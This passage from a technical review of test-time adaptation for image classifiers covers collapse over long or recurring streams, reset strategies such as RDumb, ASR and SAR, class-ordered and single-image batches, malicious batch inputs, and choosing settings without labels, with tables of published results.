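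At first, the features of the test images formed tighter clusters close to the matching training classes, and accuracy rose. Later, the clusters moved away from the training classes, and accuracy fell. The clusters became tighter in more than 98% of cases across both phases, so tight clustering alone did not mean the network was still accurate. In the later phase, changes in the clusters' distance from the training classes had a correlation of −0.79 with changes in accuracy.

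This resembles the mismatch that Liu and colleagues found in test-time training, since Tent also changes the features but not the final classifier.

Another experiment in the paper challenges a common explanation of why Tent works, that correct predictions outweigh wrong ones. The researchers removed every image that the network initially classified correctly and ran Tent on the rest. Accuracy on a separate set still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when they used all the images. It rose by 7.9 points even when they removed every image whose true class was among the network's top ten guesses. Wrong predictions evidently contain useful information about which images belong together.

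The same account led to a way to estimate accuracy on a test set without labels. If the network's features are already well clustered, adaptation should change few predictions. The researchers ran RDumb for 1,000 steps and counted how many of the first 1,000 predictions changed, giving more weight to those that were initially confident. Once calibrated on labelled images with other corruptions, the method estimated accuracy on 23 datasets with an average error of 5.75 points.

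### Returning to the same corruptions

A surveillance camera records the same day and night conditions repeatedly. To mimic this, *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) repeated the same sequence of corruptions 20 times. A network that accumulates useful knowledge should do better on later repetitions, or at least no worse.

The table gives error rates on ImageNet-C. RoTTA is an earlier method designed for streams in which images of the same class arrive together, as they did here. ROID repeatedly mixes the adapted weights with the original ones.

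| Method | Visit 1 | Visit 5 | Visit 10 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| EATA | 60.4% | 79.1% | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| RoTTA | 68.3% | 68.4% | 96.6% | 99.6% |
| RDumb | 72.2% | 72.2% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| ROID | 62.7% | 62.5% | 62.6% | 62.5% |
| PeTTA | 65.3% | 59.4% | 60.0% | 60.2% |

EATA had one of the lowest errors on the first visit but was worse than the static network by the sixth. RoTTA improved until the third visit, then also collapsed. A single-pass test would have ranked both methods above RDumb.

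Hoang and colleagues define collapse as the probability that the network predicts a class falling to zero while that class still occurs in the stream. This is narrower than defining it as a fall below the static network's accuracy. They studied how collapse happens using a simple classifier for points from two overlapping classes, with means of 0 and 2. The classifier estimates the mean and variance of each class. It assigns each new point to the likelier class, then moves each class's estimates slightly towards the points just assigned to it.

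Without interference, this classifier stayed accurate. Hoang and colleagues then took 10% of the points it had correctly assigned to class 1 and relabelled them as class 0. The estimated mean of class 0 moved towards class 1, so the classifier assigned more points from class 1 to class 0, which moved the mean further. Eventually, the classifier assigned every point to class 0.

Let D be the distance between the true means, d the distance from the estimated mean of class 0 to the true mean of class 1, and ε the share of points assigned to class 0 that really belong to class 1. Their analysis shows that d shrinks whenever

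ε > 1 − d/D

At the start, d equals D, so any errors make d shrink. But with D = 2 and ε fixed at 10%, d stops shrinking at 1.8. A constant error rate therefore does limited damage, and collapse requires the rate to keep increasing as the estimate moves.

The analysis also implies that similar classes are at greater risk of collapse. After 20 visits to CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA labelled almost every animal "deer" and almost every vehicle "airplane". Its error had risen from 24.6% to 70.3%, compared with 43.5% for the static network.

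Hoang and colleagues' method, PeTTA, monitors how far the average features of each predicted class have moved from those of the training data. As the distance grows, it slows the updates and pulls the weights more strongly towards their trained values. It also trains the network to keep its predictions close to the original model's.

Tests of PeTTA's separate parts support Press and colleagues' doubts about weight penalties. Without any protection, the average error on ImageNet-C over 20 visits was 93.4%, and a fixed weight penalty lowered it only to 92.9%. Matching the original model's predictions lowered it to 68.1%, and the full method lowered it to 60.5%. PeTTA needs feature statistics from the training distribution, which a developer may not have.

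The comparison between PeTTA and RDumb is less certain. Hoang and colleagues say RDumb resets after every 1,000 images, but Press and colleagues reset it after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. If Hoang and colleagues ran it as they describe, their version had little time to adapt between resets. On a CCC stream where the static network was about 17% accurate, they report an average accuracy of 36% for PeTTA and 25% for RDumb. Press and colleagues reported 38.9% for RDumb at the same difficulty.

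### A stream on which Tent survived

Long streams do not always cause collapse. Tent has no safeguard against it, but it did not collapse when Press and colleagues repeated the most severe CIFAR-10-C corruptions until it had processed 100 million images, more than 13 times as many as in a CCC run.

The shared-bias example suggests a reason. On CIFAR-10-C, new normalization statistics alone give about 80% accuracy, so the network starts with fairly distinct classes and many confident predictions. On the medium CCC runs, they give only 28%. But the CIFAR-10-C experiments also used 10 classes instead of 1,000, smaller images and a different network, and no experiment separated these effects.

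Some methods did perform poorly on other streams made from CIFAR-10-C. When Wang and colleagues gradually raised and lowered the severity of each corruption, Tent's average error was 30.7%, compared with 24.8% for the static network. When Hoang and colleagues grouped images by class, EATA's error was already 81.6% on the first visit. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), a version of CoTTA eventually did worse than the method it was compared with during 100 passes through the corruptions. Success on one very long stream therefore doesn't show that a method will work on another stream made from the same photographs.

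### Resetting only when collapse threatens

RDumb resets the network on a fixed schedule, whether or not the network has begun to collapse. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) measured the immediate effect of these resets on hard CCC images by comparing accuracy over the ten batches before and after each one. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by 11.55 points on average, and the rest raised it by 4.32 points on average. Across all resets, accuracy fell by an average of about two points, so resetting helped overall only if it prevented larger losses later.

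After a harmful reset, RDumb took an average of 214 batches to regain its earlier accuracy, more than a fifth of the interval between resets.

Their method, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), looks for predictions that are concentrating on a few classes. For each batch, it averages the logits over all images, converts the averages into probabilities p, and computes

C = Σ p log p

C is the negative of the entropy. C is −6.9 if the probability is spread evenly over 1,000 classes, −2.3 if it is spread evenly over ten, and 0 if one class has all of it. The program resets when C rises above its running average. On hard CCC images, Lim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between this measure and accuracy, with greater concentration indicating lower accuracy.

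The reset usually covers only part of the network. It starts with the layers nearest the output, where earlier research had found that damage from wrong labels begins, and includes more layers the further C rises above its average. The method also keeps a record of weights from before earlier resets and pulls the most important weights back towards their recorded values, so that a reset does not erase everything the network has learned.

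Lim and colleagues added fixed and adaptive resets to the same three methods. The table gives accuracy on CCC.

| Method | Difficulty | No resets | Every 1,000 steps | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EATA without its penalty | Medium | 19.0% | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| EATA without its penalty | Hard | 0.3% | 9.8% | 17.1% |
| EATA | Medium | 39.2% | 39.9% | 40.8% |
| EATA | Hard | 0.8% | 11.1% | 16.2% |
| ROID | Medium | 40.5% | 40.1% | 42.8% |
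| ROID | Hard | 12.5% | 15.4% | 22.2% |

Adaptive resets helped most on the hard images. The best method classified fewer than a quarter of them correctly, compared with only about 1% for the static network.

Much of ASR's gain came from resetting only part of the network. In a test with ROID on hard images, accuracy was 21.4% with ASR and 16.0% when every reset covered all the layers. About 38% of ASR's resets lowered accuracy, but by only 2.5 points on average, and the network recovered in 32 batches. ASR's extra computation increased the time per batch from 0.125 to 0.2 seconds.

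Fixed resets did worse when the corruptions changed at irregular intervals. ROID's accuracy on hard images was 16.5% without resets, 16.0% with fixed resets and 21.6% with ASR.

These experiments also show how much results depend on the implementation. EATA without its penalty averaged 19.0% at medium difficulty here, compared with 1.1% in the 2023 tests. With the penalty, EATA collapsed to 0.8% on the hard images, whereas Press and colleagues had reported 8.7%. PeTTA had beaten RDumb by 11 points in the CCC test in its own paper, but reached only 22.6% at medium difficulty in these experiments.

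*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) uses a simpler trigger. It tracks the average entropy of the predictions and resets the model when the current entropy is more than 2.5 standard deviations from that average. Another version measures how far the predicted probabilities have moved from a reference distribution.

On medium CCC runs, RDumb averaged 41.6%, the entropy trigger 44.2% and the other trigger 43.8%. The entropy trigger gained 5.7 points over RDumb when the corruptions changed fastest but only 0.5 when they changed slowest. Moving the weights halfway back to their trained values, instead of fully resetting them, removed almost all of the average gain. Mishra's runs had one million images each, so they are weaker evidence of long-term stability than the original runs of 7.5 million.

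The entropy trigger also responds to any sudden change in the predictions, so a change in weather can set it off while the network is still adapting well. A slow collapse may not set it off, because the running average moves with the predictions.

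## Small, class-ordered, mixed and hostile test batches

Unlike a static classifier, a classifier that normalizes with the statistics of the current batch can classify the same image differently depending on the other images in the batch, because the mean it subtracts is computed over the whole batch.

Suppose a feature averages 0 for cats and 4 for dogs, and the classifier answers "dog" when the normalized feature is above zero. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the mean is 2, so subtracting it puts the average cat at −2 and the average dog at +2. A batch of dogs alone has a mean of 4, so subtracting it puts the average dog at 0, on the classifier's decision boundary. Accuracy also drops when the batch is only mostly dogs. If images vary around their class average with a standard deviation of 1, the classifier misclassifies 2% of the dogs in a balanced batch, 34% in a batch that is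 nine-tenths dogs, and half in a batch of dogs alone.

Mixed corruptions cause a different error. In the earlier example of batch normalization, a feature was 3 or 7 on clean images, and fog added 10. If half the images in a batch are foggy, the feature takes the values 3, 7, 13 and 17, and normalization turns them into about −1.3, −0.6, 0.6 and 1.3. The sign of the feature now depends on whether the image is foggy, not on which kind of image it is.

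When a test batch contains only one image, a convolutional network can compute normalization statistics only from positions within that image. Subtracting a feature's mean over those positions removes its overall level, which the network may need to identify the object.

Gradient steps add a slower dependence because each batch changes the weights used on later inputs. Three studies from 2022 and 2023 tested both effects on streams less orderly than the usual benchmarks.

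### LAME: correcting the outputs and leaving the weights alone

In *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022) looked for a method that would be safe to use without knowing in advance what the stream will look like. They built 12 development scenarios from three sets of images, with class proportions that were equal or very unequal and images that were shuffled or grouped by class or corruption. When they tuned Tent on one scenario and ran it on another, its accuracy fell as much as 66 points below that of the static network.

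Performance dropped most on grouped or unbalanced streams. If several batches contain only one class, entropy minimization keeps moving the class boundary away from those examples, and the boundary may have passed another class by the time it arrives. In one class-ordered test, the network collapsed at two of three learning rates, with no clear warning in the entropy curves.

The final comparison used the settings that worked best on average in development, unchanged, on seven new scenarios, including two sets of videos. The table gives average accuracy. The two ResNet-50 networks have the same design but come from different training runs.

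| Network | Static | Tent | LAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original release | 52.1% | 49.7% | 55.7% |
| ResNet-50, Torchvision release | 53.4% | 28.5% | 57.7% |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 67.7% | 54.0% | 71.2% |

LAME, their own method, never changes the network. It adjusts the class probabilities within each batch so that images with similar features get similar answers. If q_i is the network's prediction for image i and z_i the corrected one, LAME minimizes

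Σ_i KL(z_i ‖ q_i) − Σ_ij w_ij z_i · z_j

The first term measures how far the corrected predictions depart from the network's own. The second rewards agreement between images i and j in proportion to w_ij, the similarity of their features. The program solves this by repeating one update for every image i and class k:

z_ik ∝ q_ik × exp(Σ_j w_ij z_jk)

Suppose the network assigns an image a probability of 0.4 for "dog" and 0.6 for "cat". Two similar images, each with w = 0.5, have a probability of 0.9 for "dog". The update multiplies 0.4 by exp(0.9) and 0.6 by exp(0.1). After rescaling, "dog" has a probability of 0.60 and becomes the answer.

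LAME works well when neighbouring inputs share a class. On the three grouped test scenarios, it gained an average of 6.7 points over the static network. In a shuffled batch of 64 images from 1,000 classes, few images share a class with another, and in the worst cases LAME scored about half a point below the static network. With a batch of one, it can't change the prediction.

LAME also does not learn from the stream, so its features for noisy images do not improve however many it processes. But a misleading batch cannot harm predictions on the next one, and LAME needs about half the time and memory of methods that compute gradients.

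### NOTE: streams in which neighbours share a class

Test data can arrive in long runs of one class, as when a car on a motorway encounters mostly other cars or a person wearing a motion sensor sleeps for hours. Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) measured how such runs affect adaptation in *NOTE*. They reordered CIFAR-10-C so that images of the same class tended to arrive together, sorted ImageNet-C by class, and compared the results with those on shuffled versions. The table gives error rates at the highest corruption severity, with a batch size of 64 for the methods that need batches.

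| Method | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10-C, class runs | ImageNet-C, shuffled | ImageNet-C, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 42.3% | 42.3% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| New normalization statistics | 21.6% | 73.4% | 76.0% | 96.9% |
| Tent | 18.8% | 76.4% | 76.0% | 96.9% |
| CoTTA | 17.8% | 75.5% | 71.5% | 97.0% |
| LAME | 44.1% | 36.2% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| NOTE | 20.1% | 21.1% | 70.3% | 80.6% |

Changing only the order of the images turned large gains into large losses. On long shuffled streams, gradient steps had caused the collapse and new statistics alone had been safe, but on the reordered streams the statistics caused most of the added error. On CIFAR-10-C, they added 31 points to the static network's error, and Tent's gradient steps added three more. By contrast, updating the 2010 language model seemed to fail when neighbouring sentences had too little in common.

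NOTE changes both parts of the procedure. Its normalization layer treats each input separately and uses the stored training mean unless the input's own average is too far from it to be explained by chance. If the stored mean is 5, the stored standard deviation is 2 and the layer averages over 16 positions, chance variation in the average is about 2/√16 = 0.5. NOTE allows a difference of four times that, or 2. An image with an average of 6 is therefore normalized with the stored mean of 5. A foggy image with an average of 15 exceeds the allowed difference by 8, so the layer raises the mean by 8, to 13. It corrects the variance in a similar way.

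As a side effect, the correction removes differences between the averages of foggy images, because every image whose average is more than 2 above the stored mean ends up exactly 2 above the mean the layer uses. NOTE therefore also moves the stored statistics slowly towards the new conditions, using a small memory of recent inputs.

The memory holds 64 inputs, selected to keep the predicted classes balanced. If cars are the most common class in it and a pedestrian arrives, the pedestrian replaces a random car. A new car can replace only a stored car, and the chance that it does falls as more cars arrive. After every 64 inputs, the program updates the statistics from the memory and takes one gradient step on the scale and shift weights to reduce entropy.

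On the CIFAR-10-C stream with runs of the same class, the error was 24.6% with the new layer alone, 27.5% with the memory alone and 21.1% with both. Gong and colleagues also tested three streams that kept the order in which the data were recorded. On driving images with simulated rain, the static network's error was 12.3%, Tent's was 39.6% and NOTE's was 10.9%. The difference between NOTE and the static network was smaller than the variation between repeated trials. NOTE's gain was clearer on accelerometer recordings of human activity, where it lowered the error from 62.6% to 51.0%.

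NOTE cannot adapt an arbitrary trained model, because its normalization layer has to be in place during the original training. It also does not apply directly to transformers without batch normalization. When the stream is shuffled, the memory lowers accuracy somewhat. On shuffled CIFAR-10-C, the error was 20.1% with the memory and 17.6% for a version that updated directly on each batch. Because the true classes are unknown, the memory is balanced using the network's predictions, so wrong predictions can leave it unbalanced.

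RoTTA, introduced in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (2023), combines similar ideas by normalizing with slowly changing global statistics and training on a class-balanced memory. *ADVMEM* (2025) reports that RoTTA still did 28% worse when tracks of moving objects arrived in bursts of one class than when the tracks came in random order. The suggested reason is that the memory starts empty, so it has no examples of classes that appear late. Hoang and colleagues also made RoTTA collapse by repeating a stream.

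Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, put a number on how much information a correlated batch loses. If ϱ, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the dependence between inputs fades, a batch of B inputs gives a gradient about as reliable as an independent batch of size

B / (1 + 4√ϱ / (1 − √ϱ))

A batch of 64 is equivalent to about 13 independent inputs when ϱ = 0.25, and to fewer than two when ϱ = 0.81. The formula uses an upper bound on the noise, so the real reduction may be smaller. It also covers only gradient noise, not the information that normalization removes. Gong and colleagues found that larger batches restored much of the lost accuracy, because a longer stretch of the stream contains more classes, but predictions are then delayed until the batch fills.

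The order of a stream can also be useful. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) treats recent predictions as evidence about the next class. The method improved results on camera-trap images, wearable sensors and social media posts, and can work on top of Tent or MEMO. An optional check moves its predictions back towards the original ones when the order seems uninformative. This reduces the gain on strongly ordered streams but prevents significant losses on nearly shuffled ones.

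### SAR: single images, mixed corruptions and sorted classes

Niu, Wu and colleagues, who had developed EATA, tested three networks on difficult streams of ImageNet-C images in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023). They fed the images to each network one at a time, mixed all 15 corruptions together, or sorted the images by class. The networks were a ResNet-50 with batch normalization, a ResNet-50 with group normalization, and a vision transformer with *layer normalization*, which, like group normalization, computes its statistics within each input. The table gives average accuracy at the highest severity.

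| Stream | Normalization | Static | MEMO | Tent | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image at a time | Batch | 18.0% | 23.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | – |
| One image at a time | Group | 30.6% | 31.2% | 21.5% | 36.5% | 34.5% |
| One image at a time | Layer | 29.9% | 39.1% | 47.7% | 46.6% | 56.3% |
| Mixed corruptions | Batch | 18.0% | 23.9% | 2.3% | 26.8% | – |
| Mixed corruptions | Group | 30.6% | 31.2% | 13.4% | 38.1% | 38.3% |
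| Mixed corruptions | Layer | 29.9% | 39.1% | 16.5% | 55.7% | 57.1% |
| Sorted classes | Batch | 18.0% | 24.0% | 2.1% | 0.9% | – |
| Sorted classes | Group | 30.6% | 31.3% | 22.0% | 31.6% | 37.2% |
| Sorted classes | Layer | 29.9% | 39.1% | 47.3% | 49.9% | 58.0% |

With batch normalization, Tent failed on all three streams, and with single images both Tent and EATA did no better than guessing. Tent did better on average with the other two networks, which do not normalize over the batch, but it still succeeded under some shifts and collapsed under others. When Tent adapted the network with group normalization one image at a time, accuracy rose slightly under brightness changes, from 69.3% to 70.4%, but fell from 33.6% to 1.4% in fog.

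Niu and colleagues tracked the second network's gradient as it adapted to images with severe Gaussian noise. When the network began to assign every image to one class, the length of the gradient jumped and then fell to almost zero. At medium severity, the gradient stayed steady and the network did not collapse. They concluded that a few noisy images with very large gradients were pushing the weights toward collapse.

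The obvious remedy is to limit the size of each gradient. With a tight limit, the network hardly improved on its static version, and with a loose one it still collapsed. Suitable limits also vary between networks and corruptions. SAR, their method, therefore uses three other safeguards:

1. It skips uncertain images, using the same entropy threshold as EATA. This removes many of the images with large gradients.
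2. It looks for weights around which the entropy is flat. The program finds the small change to the weights that would raise entropy most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights.
3. It restores the trained weights when the running average of entropy falls close to zero, since a collapsed network is almost certain of every answer.

The second safeguard minimizes

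max E(θ + ε), over all changes ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

where E is the entropy and ρ is 0.05. Suppose two settings of the weights both give an entropy of 0.1, but a change of length 0.05 could raise it to 0.5 at one and only to 0.12 at the other. Ordinary entropy minimization has no preference between them, while SAR prefers the second. A large, misleading step from there does less harm.

Each safeguard improved accuracy for at least one network. When the test data was sorted by class, the transformer's average accuracy rose from 47.6% with entropy minimization alone to 53.1% after adding the filter, 54.5% after also adding the search for flat regions, and 58.2% after also adding resets. Nearly all the benefit of resets came from snow and frost, where the network collapsed without them. The network with group normalization gained 7.1 points from the filter, 5.3 from the flat-region search and nothing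 from resets.

SAR excludes the many existing networks that use batch normalization. It also does not learn from the images the network is most uncertain about, which may be most of them under a severe shift. It resets the network only when predictions become extremely certain, so a network can do worse than its static version without triggering a reset. On sorted images with elastic distortion, the ResNet with group normalization scored 7.1% with SAR and 18.7% without adaptation. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) introduces a successor that also penalizes features for becoming redundant or favouring a few classes.

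MEMO scored almost the same on all three streams because it resets after every image. It took 55,980 seconds to process 50,000 images, compared with 110 for Tent and 115 for SAR.

### One or two images at a time

Most methods designed for larger batches still fail on very small ones. Lim and colleagues tested their adaptive resets on an easy CCC stream, on which a static ResNet-50 is right about 34% of the time. With batches of four, ROID scored 16.9% without resets, 17.9% with fixed resets and 25.6% with adaptive ones. With batches of two, the scores were 0.1%, 5.9% and 6.5%. With single images, every continual method they tried scored close to 0.1%, the rate for guessing. They suggest collecting inputs until there are enough for an update.

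Updating different layers can help. In *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), ROID had an error of 95.8% on ImageNet-C with batches of two when it updated the batch normalization layers, and 76.9% when it updated newly added layers instead. The same change hardly helped Tent, whose error stayed near 99%.

Some newer methods work almost as well on single images as on large batches. The method in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) scored 43.5% on ImageNet-R with single images and 43.6% with batches of 64. The static model scored 41.8%, so the gain was modest.

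*The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) introduces OriTTA, a method that handles one image at a time, whether the images arrive shuffled or in class order. A corruption moves an image's features, but the final classifier stays fixed, so the method can work out in advance where each class's features should lie. Before use, it generates one artificial image for each class by adjusting pixels until the network assigns that class a high probability. It uses these images and the classifier's weights to set a target point for each class. During use, it moves an image's features towards the target for their predicted class, but only if they already lie fairly close to it.

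OriTTA also keeps one input per predicted class in memory and regularly reclassifies them. If the network now puts too many of these inputs in the same class, the program restores the trained weights. Lim and colleagues' trigger is based on concentrated predictions in the incoming batch, so a long run of real dogs could look like a collapse, a confusion that a memory covering every class avoids.

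On shuffled single images from ImageNet-C, Tent averaged 24.1% accuracy with a ResNet-50, SAR 35.9%, the best earlier method 46.9% and OriTTA 49.6%. OriTTA had the highest average in all 16 combinations of network, stream order and reset schedule. Hwang and colleagues also repeated the fog test 100 times. Recent methods collapsed in up to two thirds of the runs and OriTTA in none, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a method is stable.

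### Several corruptions at once

Even without batch normalization, one set of weights must adapt to several shifts at once when the stream is mixed. *MoETTA* (2025) compared the overall directions in which the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions moved the weights. The average cosine similarity between them was 0.69, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, though for some pairs it was close to zero. A step that suits one corruption therefore usually helps with another, but less than a step made for that other corruption would. MoETTA gives the network several sets of normalization weights so different inputs can use different adaptations.

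Another approach chooses which inputs to learn from together. *Ramen* (2026) stores the features and gradients of earlier inputs. For each new input, it uses stored ones that seem to come from the same kind of shift, while keeping the predicted classes balanced. The method in *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) also relies on similar inputs within a batch, and it continued to outperform earlier methods as the number of corruptions in each batch of 64 grew.

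These methods need enough similar inputs to form useful groups. *MixTTA* (2026) instead corrects features using the statistics of the current input, and improved results on mixed batches and single images. It lowered accuracy for a few corruptions, mostly where the method it was added to was already unstable.

### Malicious inputs

Harmless images in a batch can affect each other's predictions by accident, and an attacker can exploit this deliberately. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed that a few malicious images in a batch can change the predictions on unaltered images, which is impossible with a static classifier.

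They tested six adaptation methods on batches of 200 moderately corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, ten malicious images made the model assign a chosen wrong label to one chosen harmless image in at least 92.8% of trials with every method. The attack needed more malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, where forty succeeded in 83% to 93% of trials, depending on the method. The attack could also lower overall accuracy. With 20 malicious images in each ImageNet-C batch, Tent's error on the harmless images rose from 45.5% to 75.0%.

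Most of the weakness came from the normalization statistics, so Wu and colleagues tried to make those harder to manipulate. They mixed in the stored training statistics with a weight of 0.6, and used only the stored statistics in some of the last layers. They also tried networks trained to resist manipulated images. The two changes to normalization cut the attack's success rate by about 50 percentage points on a standard network, with almost no loss of accuracy on corrupted images. Adding more malicious images could still overcome these defences.

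The attacker in these experiments knew the network's current weights and could see everyone else's images in the batch. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, gave the attacker only the original trained weights and the answers to the attacker's own queries. With this limited access, Wu and colleagues' attack raised Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C from 19.7% to 26.0%, and CoTTA's only from 16.5% to 17.7%.

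Su and colleagues then developed stronger attacks for the same restricted setting. The table gives each method's error rate on harmless images under the most damaging attack they tested, with the attacks spread evenly through the stream.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, attacked | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 43.8% | 43.8% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
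| Tent | 19.7% | 73.9% | 63.5% | 78.0% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 26.8% | 61.3% | 72.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% | 63.0% | 68.8% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% | 53.4% | 59.9% |

Limiting the attacker to realistic access therefore reduces the risk greatly for some methods and much less for others. Under attack on CIFAR-10-C, Tent did far worse than a static network and EATA, at 45.2%, did slightly worse, while CoTTA and ROID kept most of their advantage. On ImageNet-C, even Tent remained more accurate than the static network, which misclassified four out of five images.

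These figures measure average error, whereas Wu and colleagues' most striking result concerned a single chosen image. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes a similar attack that affects only selected inputs while the model behaves almost normally on the rest, so steady overall accuracy doesn't rule out an attack.

Safeguards against accidental errors also protect against deliberate ones. Su and colleagues added several to plain entropy minimization on CIFAR-10-C and measured the error under their two attacks:

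| Safeguards | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| Skip uncertain images | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| Also compare altered copies of each image | 20.1% | 24.0% |
| Also learn from a slowly changing teacher | 19.8% | 20.2% |

Randomly restoring some of the trained weights helped on its own but added nothing to the other three. CoTTA already used altered copies and a slow teacher, which probably explains its resistance.

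Later defences continue along both lines. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes MedBN, which normalizes with the median of a batch instead of the mean. If a feature takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90, the mean is 20 but the median is 3, so one extreme input has little influence on the median. The paper's own defence is a separate module that developers can add to existing adaptation methods.

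MEMO avoids the risk because no input can affect another. NOTE normalizes each input separately, so inputs in the same batch don't affect each other, but its updates still carry over to later inputs. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the model open to attack.

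## Choosing settings without labels

Every adaptation method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate, the number of steps per batch, the threshold for skipping uncertain images and the interval between resets. Developers normally choose the values that score best on labelled examples. Krause and colleagues could do this for dynamic evaluation because any validation text contains its own correct answers. An image classifier in use receives no labels, so developers cannot measure which settings work best.

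A poorly chosen setting can make an otherwise effective method fail. When Press and colleagues raised EATA's entropy threshold from 0.4 ln C to 0.7 ln C, its accuracy fell almost to chance at all three difficulty levels of their benchmark. RDumb, which filters images in the same way but resets every 1,000 steps, did not collapse.

Theory is of little help in choosing settings. Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier analyses give no general guarantee for streams that are unlabelled, changing and correlated all at once.

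### How much depends on tuning

In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared ten methods in one benchmark and found that good settings are extremely hard to choose, because each batch changes the model that processes later batches.

One experiment used the true labels to keep whichever version of the model did best on each batch, and performance soon suffered. The best version for one batch can be a poor starting point for the next. If seven of the ten images in a batch are cats, for example, a version biased towards "cat" may score highest, and the model then carries that bias into later batches. Even a developer with labels would therefore have to judge settings over several consecutive batches.

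Zhao and colleagues found that the benefit of adaptation also varies greatly with the quality and properties of the starting model. In Press and colleagues' medium CCC runs, for example, RDumb more than doubled a ResNet-50's accuracy, but raised a MaxViT's only from 45.1% to 49.9% and a Swin transformer's from 33.2% to 36.5%. Starting accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Swin transformer started lower than the MaxViT but gained less.

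The benchmark covered natural shifts, misleading correlations, changed class proportions and shifts that varied over time. No method handled all of them. Xiao and Snoek found that most methods focus on covariate shift, which is likely one reason.

### Selection rules that need no test labels

Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, objected that Zhao and colleagues had chosen settings using the true test labels. Choosing them this way shows how well a method could do, which may be better than it would do in practice. It can also favour methods with more settings, because more combinations give more chances of a high score. The values Cygert and colleagues considered for EATA alone allow 384 combinations, of which they tried 16.

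They ran each method with various settings and compared five ways of choosing among the runs without test labels:

- original data: the highest accuracy on labelled images from the original distribution, measured after adaptation
- another test set: the settings that worked best on a different labelled set of shifted images
- entropy: the lowest entropy on the test images
- consistency: the most similar predictions for altered copies of the same image
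- density: the tightest groups of images with similar features and similar predictions

For comparison, they also chose settings using 100 random labelled test images, and using all the test labels. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C, where the static network scored 18.0%. AdaContrast updates all the weights using a contrastive task and a consistency loss.

| Method | Original data | Another test set | Entropy | Consistency | Density | 100 labels | All labels |
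|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 28.0% | 31.1% | 1.5% | 29.8% | 28.0% | 30.3% | 31.4% |
| EATA | 28.9% | 14.6% | 2.0% | 23.4% | 19.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| SAR | 27.1% | 28.7% | 8.4% | 31.2% | 27.1% | 30.9% | 31.3% |
| AdaContrast | 33.3% | 31.8% | 33.3% | 3.9% | 31.8% | 31.8% | 33.3% |
| MEMO | 24.2% | 23.9% | 22.6% | 24.4% | 23.4% | 23.6% | 25.0% |

Choosing the settings with the lowest entropy failed badly for Tent, EATA and SAR. These methods minimize entropy, and a collapsed network has very low entropy, so the rule selects runs that collapsed. Consistency failed in the same way for AdaContrast, which trains for consistency. Cygert and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a method's settings with a measure the method doesn't optimize. They suggest consistency for entropy-minimizing methods and density for consistency-based ones. These measures usually came within a few points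 of the best settings.

The choice of rule also changed which method ranked best. EATA had the highest accuracy on ImageNet-C when all the labels were used to choose settings, but its best result without test labels was 7.1 points lower. Across the five datasets, Tent ranked above EATA under four of the five label-free rules. MEMO was the only method that worked well with every rule, because it resets after each image, so the damage from a poor setting cannot accumulate.

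Accuracy on the original data was the only measure needing no test labels that clearly separated working runs from collapsed ones, though it rarely identified the best run. It also requires labelled original data, which may be unavailable.

A hundred test labels were usually enough to find settings within one point of the best, even though an accuracy of 30% measured on 100 images has a standard error of almost five points. This works because all the runs are scored on the same images, and even a rough measurement can reject a run that has collapsed to 2% accuracy.

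Even the label-free results are somewhat optimistic. Cygert and colleagues added up each measure over the whole stream before choosing, whereas a deployed system would have to choose early or run every candidate at once. In one test of SAR, the run with the best consistency was the most accurate at first, but its accuracy then declined steadily. The better run did not overtake it on consistency until about the 1,100th batch.

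Settings were harder to choose for longer streams. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C images ten times, Tent scored 60.4% with the best settings but 28.7% with settings chosen on another test set. The density rule had matched the best settings for AdaContrast on some ordinary streams, but on a repeated ImageNet-R stream it led to 7.4% accuracy.

### Held-out data and its limits

A developer usually has some labelled data from another source. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, propose choosing all settings on the four ImageNet-C corruptions that the standard test leaves out, and using the same settings on other datasets. They note that the learning rate and the number of passes through the data are crucial for every model and method they studied.

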